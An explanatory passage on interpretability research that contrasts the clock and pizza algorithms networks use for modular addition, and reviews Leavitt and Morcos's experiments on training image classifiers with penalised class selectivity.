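Modular addition, a simpler group task, led to a similar dispute. Zhong and colleagues argued in 2023 that networks solve it with two algorithms, which they named the clock and the pizza. Both place each number a on a circle at angle wa, where w sets how many times the numbers go round the circle.

In the clock algorithm, the network multiplies coordinates to add the two angles, as if turning a clock hand by a and then by b. Answer c gets the score

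cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct sum. In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies in the direction halfway between them, or directly opposite, and doubling its angle gives w(a + b) in both cases. The score becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so a pizza network using only this circle could not distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. It also needs circles with other values of w, on which these numbers are not opposite, whereas a clock network can distinguish the sums using this circle alone.

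The two algorithms therefore differ in two measurable ways. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two input vectors, so a small change to either vector has the same effect on the output. Its confidence, unlike the clock's, also depends on a − b. Using these measures, Zhong and colleagues classified networks with ordinary attention as closer to the clock and networks with attention fixed to a plain average as closer to the pizza. They also found networks that seemed to run several algorithms in parallel.

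The 2025 paper *On the geometry and topology of representations* disputes the division, concluding that networks with fixed and with trainable attention run the same algorithm. It treats all the neurons tuned to the same w as one unit, instead of interpreting neurons and weights individually. The two kinds of network had representations of the same shape when compared this way across hundreds of circuits.

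In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that networks of several designs find the answer by combining "approximate cosets", much as knowing a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identifies it among 12 possibilities. When 12 numbers are spaced evenly so that they go round a circle three times, 0, 4 and 8 land on the same point, so a neuron that reads the circle responds to an exact coset. This cannot happen with 59 numbers, because 59 is prime. But if the 59 numbers go round 15 times, 0, 4 and 8 land within 2/59 of a circle of one another, and so form an approximate coset.

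Whether there is one mechanism or two depends partly on how detailed the description has to be. A general enough description will cover both algorithms, just as "sorting" covers many programs. But the two equations make different predictions about a − b, and a single account has to explain why networks with different attention scored differently on that measure. If every network's confidence depends on a − b to some degree, "clock" and "pizza" are two ends of a scale that Zhong and colleagues divided into two categories. If some networks' confidence doesn't depend on a − b at all, calling everything one algorithm would discard a real distinction.

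### Training networks without selective neurons

Both disputes are about how to describe what a network does. A separate question is whether it could do without the property that researchers have singled out. Many studies of image classifiers describe neurons by the class they prefer, such as cats. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need this preference. They measured it for each unit with

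SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. (The full formula adds a tiny number to avoid division by zero.) A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has an SI of 0.5.

Earlier studies had mostly disabled selective units in trained networks, with conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos describe one in which disabling selective units reduced accuracy on certain classes, not always the ones those units responded to most, while accuracy on other classes often rose enough to hide the loss. Redundancy between units can also hide it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added the average SI, multiplied by a number α, to the training objective. A negative α penalises selectivity during training and a positive one rewards it. For each setting, they trained 20 networks from different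 random weights.

| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | none detectable |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 2.5 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 20 | down about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | divided by 5 | down 0.5 points |
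| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | divided by 10 | down about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy. In ResNet18, accuracy fell significantly at the smallest reward Leavitt and Morcos tried and dropped to about 25% at the largest. They checked whether units had scored high on selectivity by being inactive on most images, which could have explained the drop, but most units were still active on at least 80% of images.

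A network might reduce a penalty on class selectivity in single units by moving the selectivity to combinations of units. To check, the researchers searched for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they changed little. The network has to separate the classes by the time it produces an answer, so class information has to become available somewhere.

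The index can also miss class information. Suppose a unit is silent for cats and equally active for the nine other classes in CIFAR-10. Its activity identifies cats perfectly, but its highest class average is 1 and the other nine classes average 8/9, so its SI is only about 0.06. A network of such units would score very low on the index even though each unit detects one class. The experiments show that networks can do well without units that respond mainly to one class, but not that they can do well without units that distinguish classes.

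Accuracy on clean test images is only one measure of whether a network needs selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos report in *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020), a Facebook AI summary of their work, that less selective networks coped better with blur and noise but were more vulnerable to images deliberately altered to fool them. In their position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they argue that researchers should state in advance which result would count against a hypothesis, and verify that a property of single neurons matters to the network before using it to explain what the network does.

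If a network trained to lack a property still performs well, that doesn't show that ordinary networks don't use the property. The training penalty produces a different network, which may do the task another way. An ordinary ResNet18 could rely heavily on its cat units even if one trained with the penalty can classify cats without them. To find out, a researcher would have to change the activity of those units in the ordinary network, in groups large enough that the remaining units can't compensate. The researcher would then compare the effect on cat classification with the effect of changing equally active but unselective units in the same layer.
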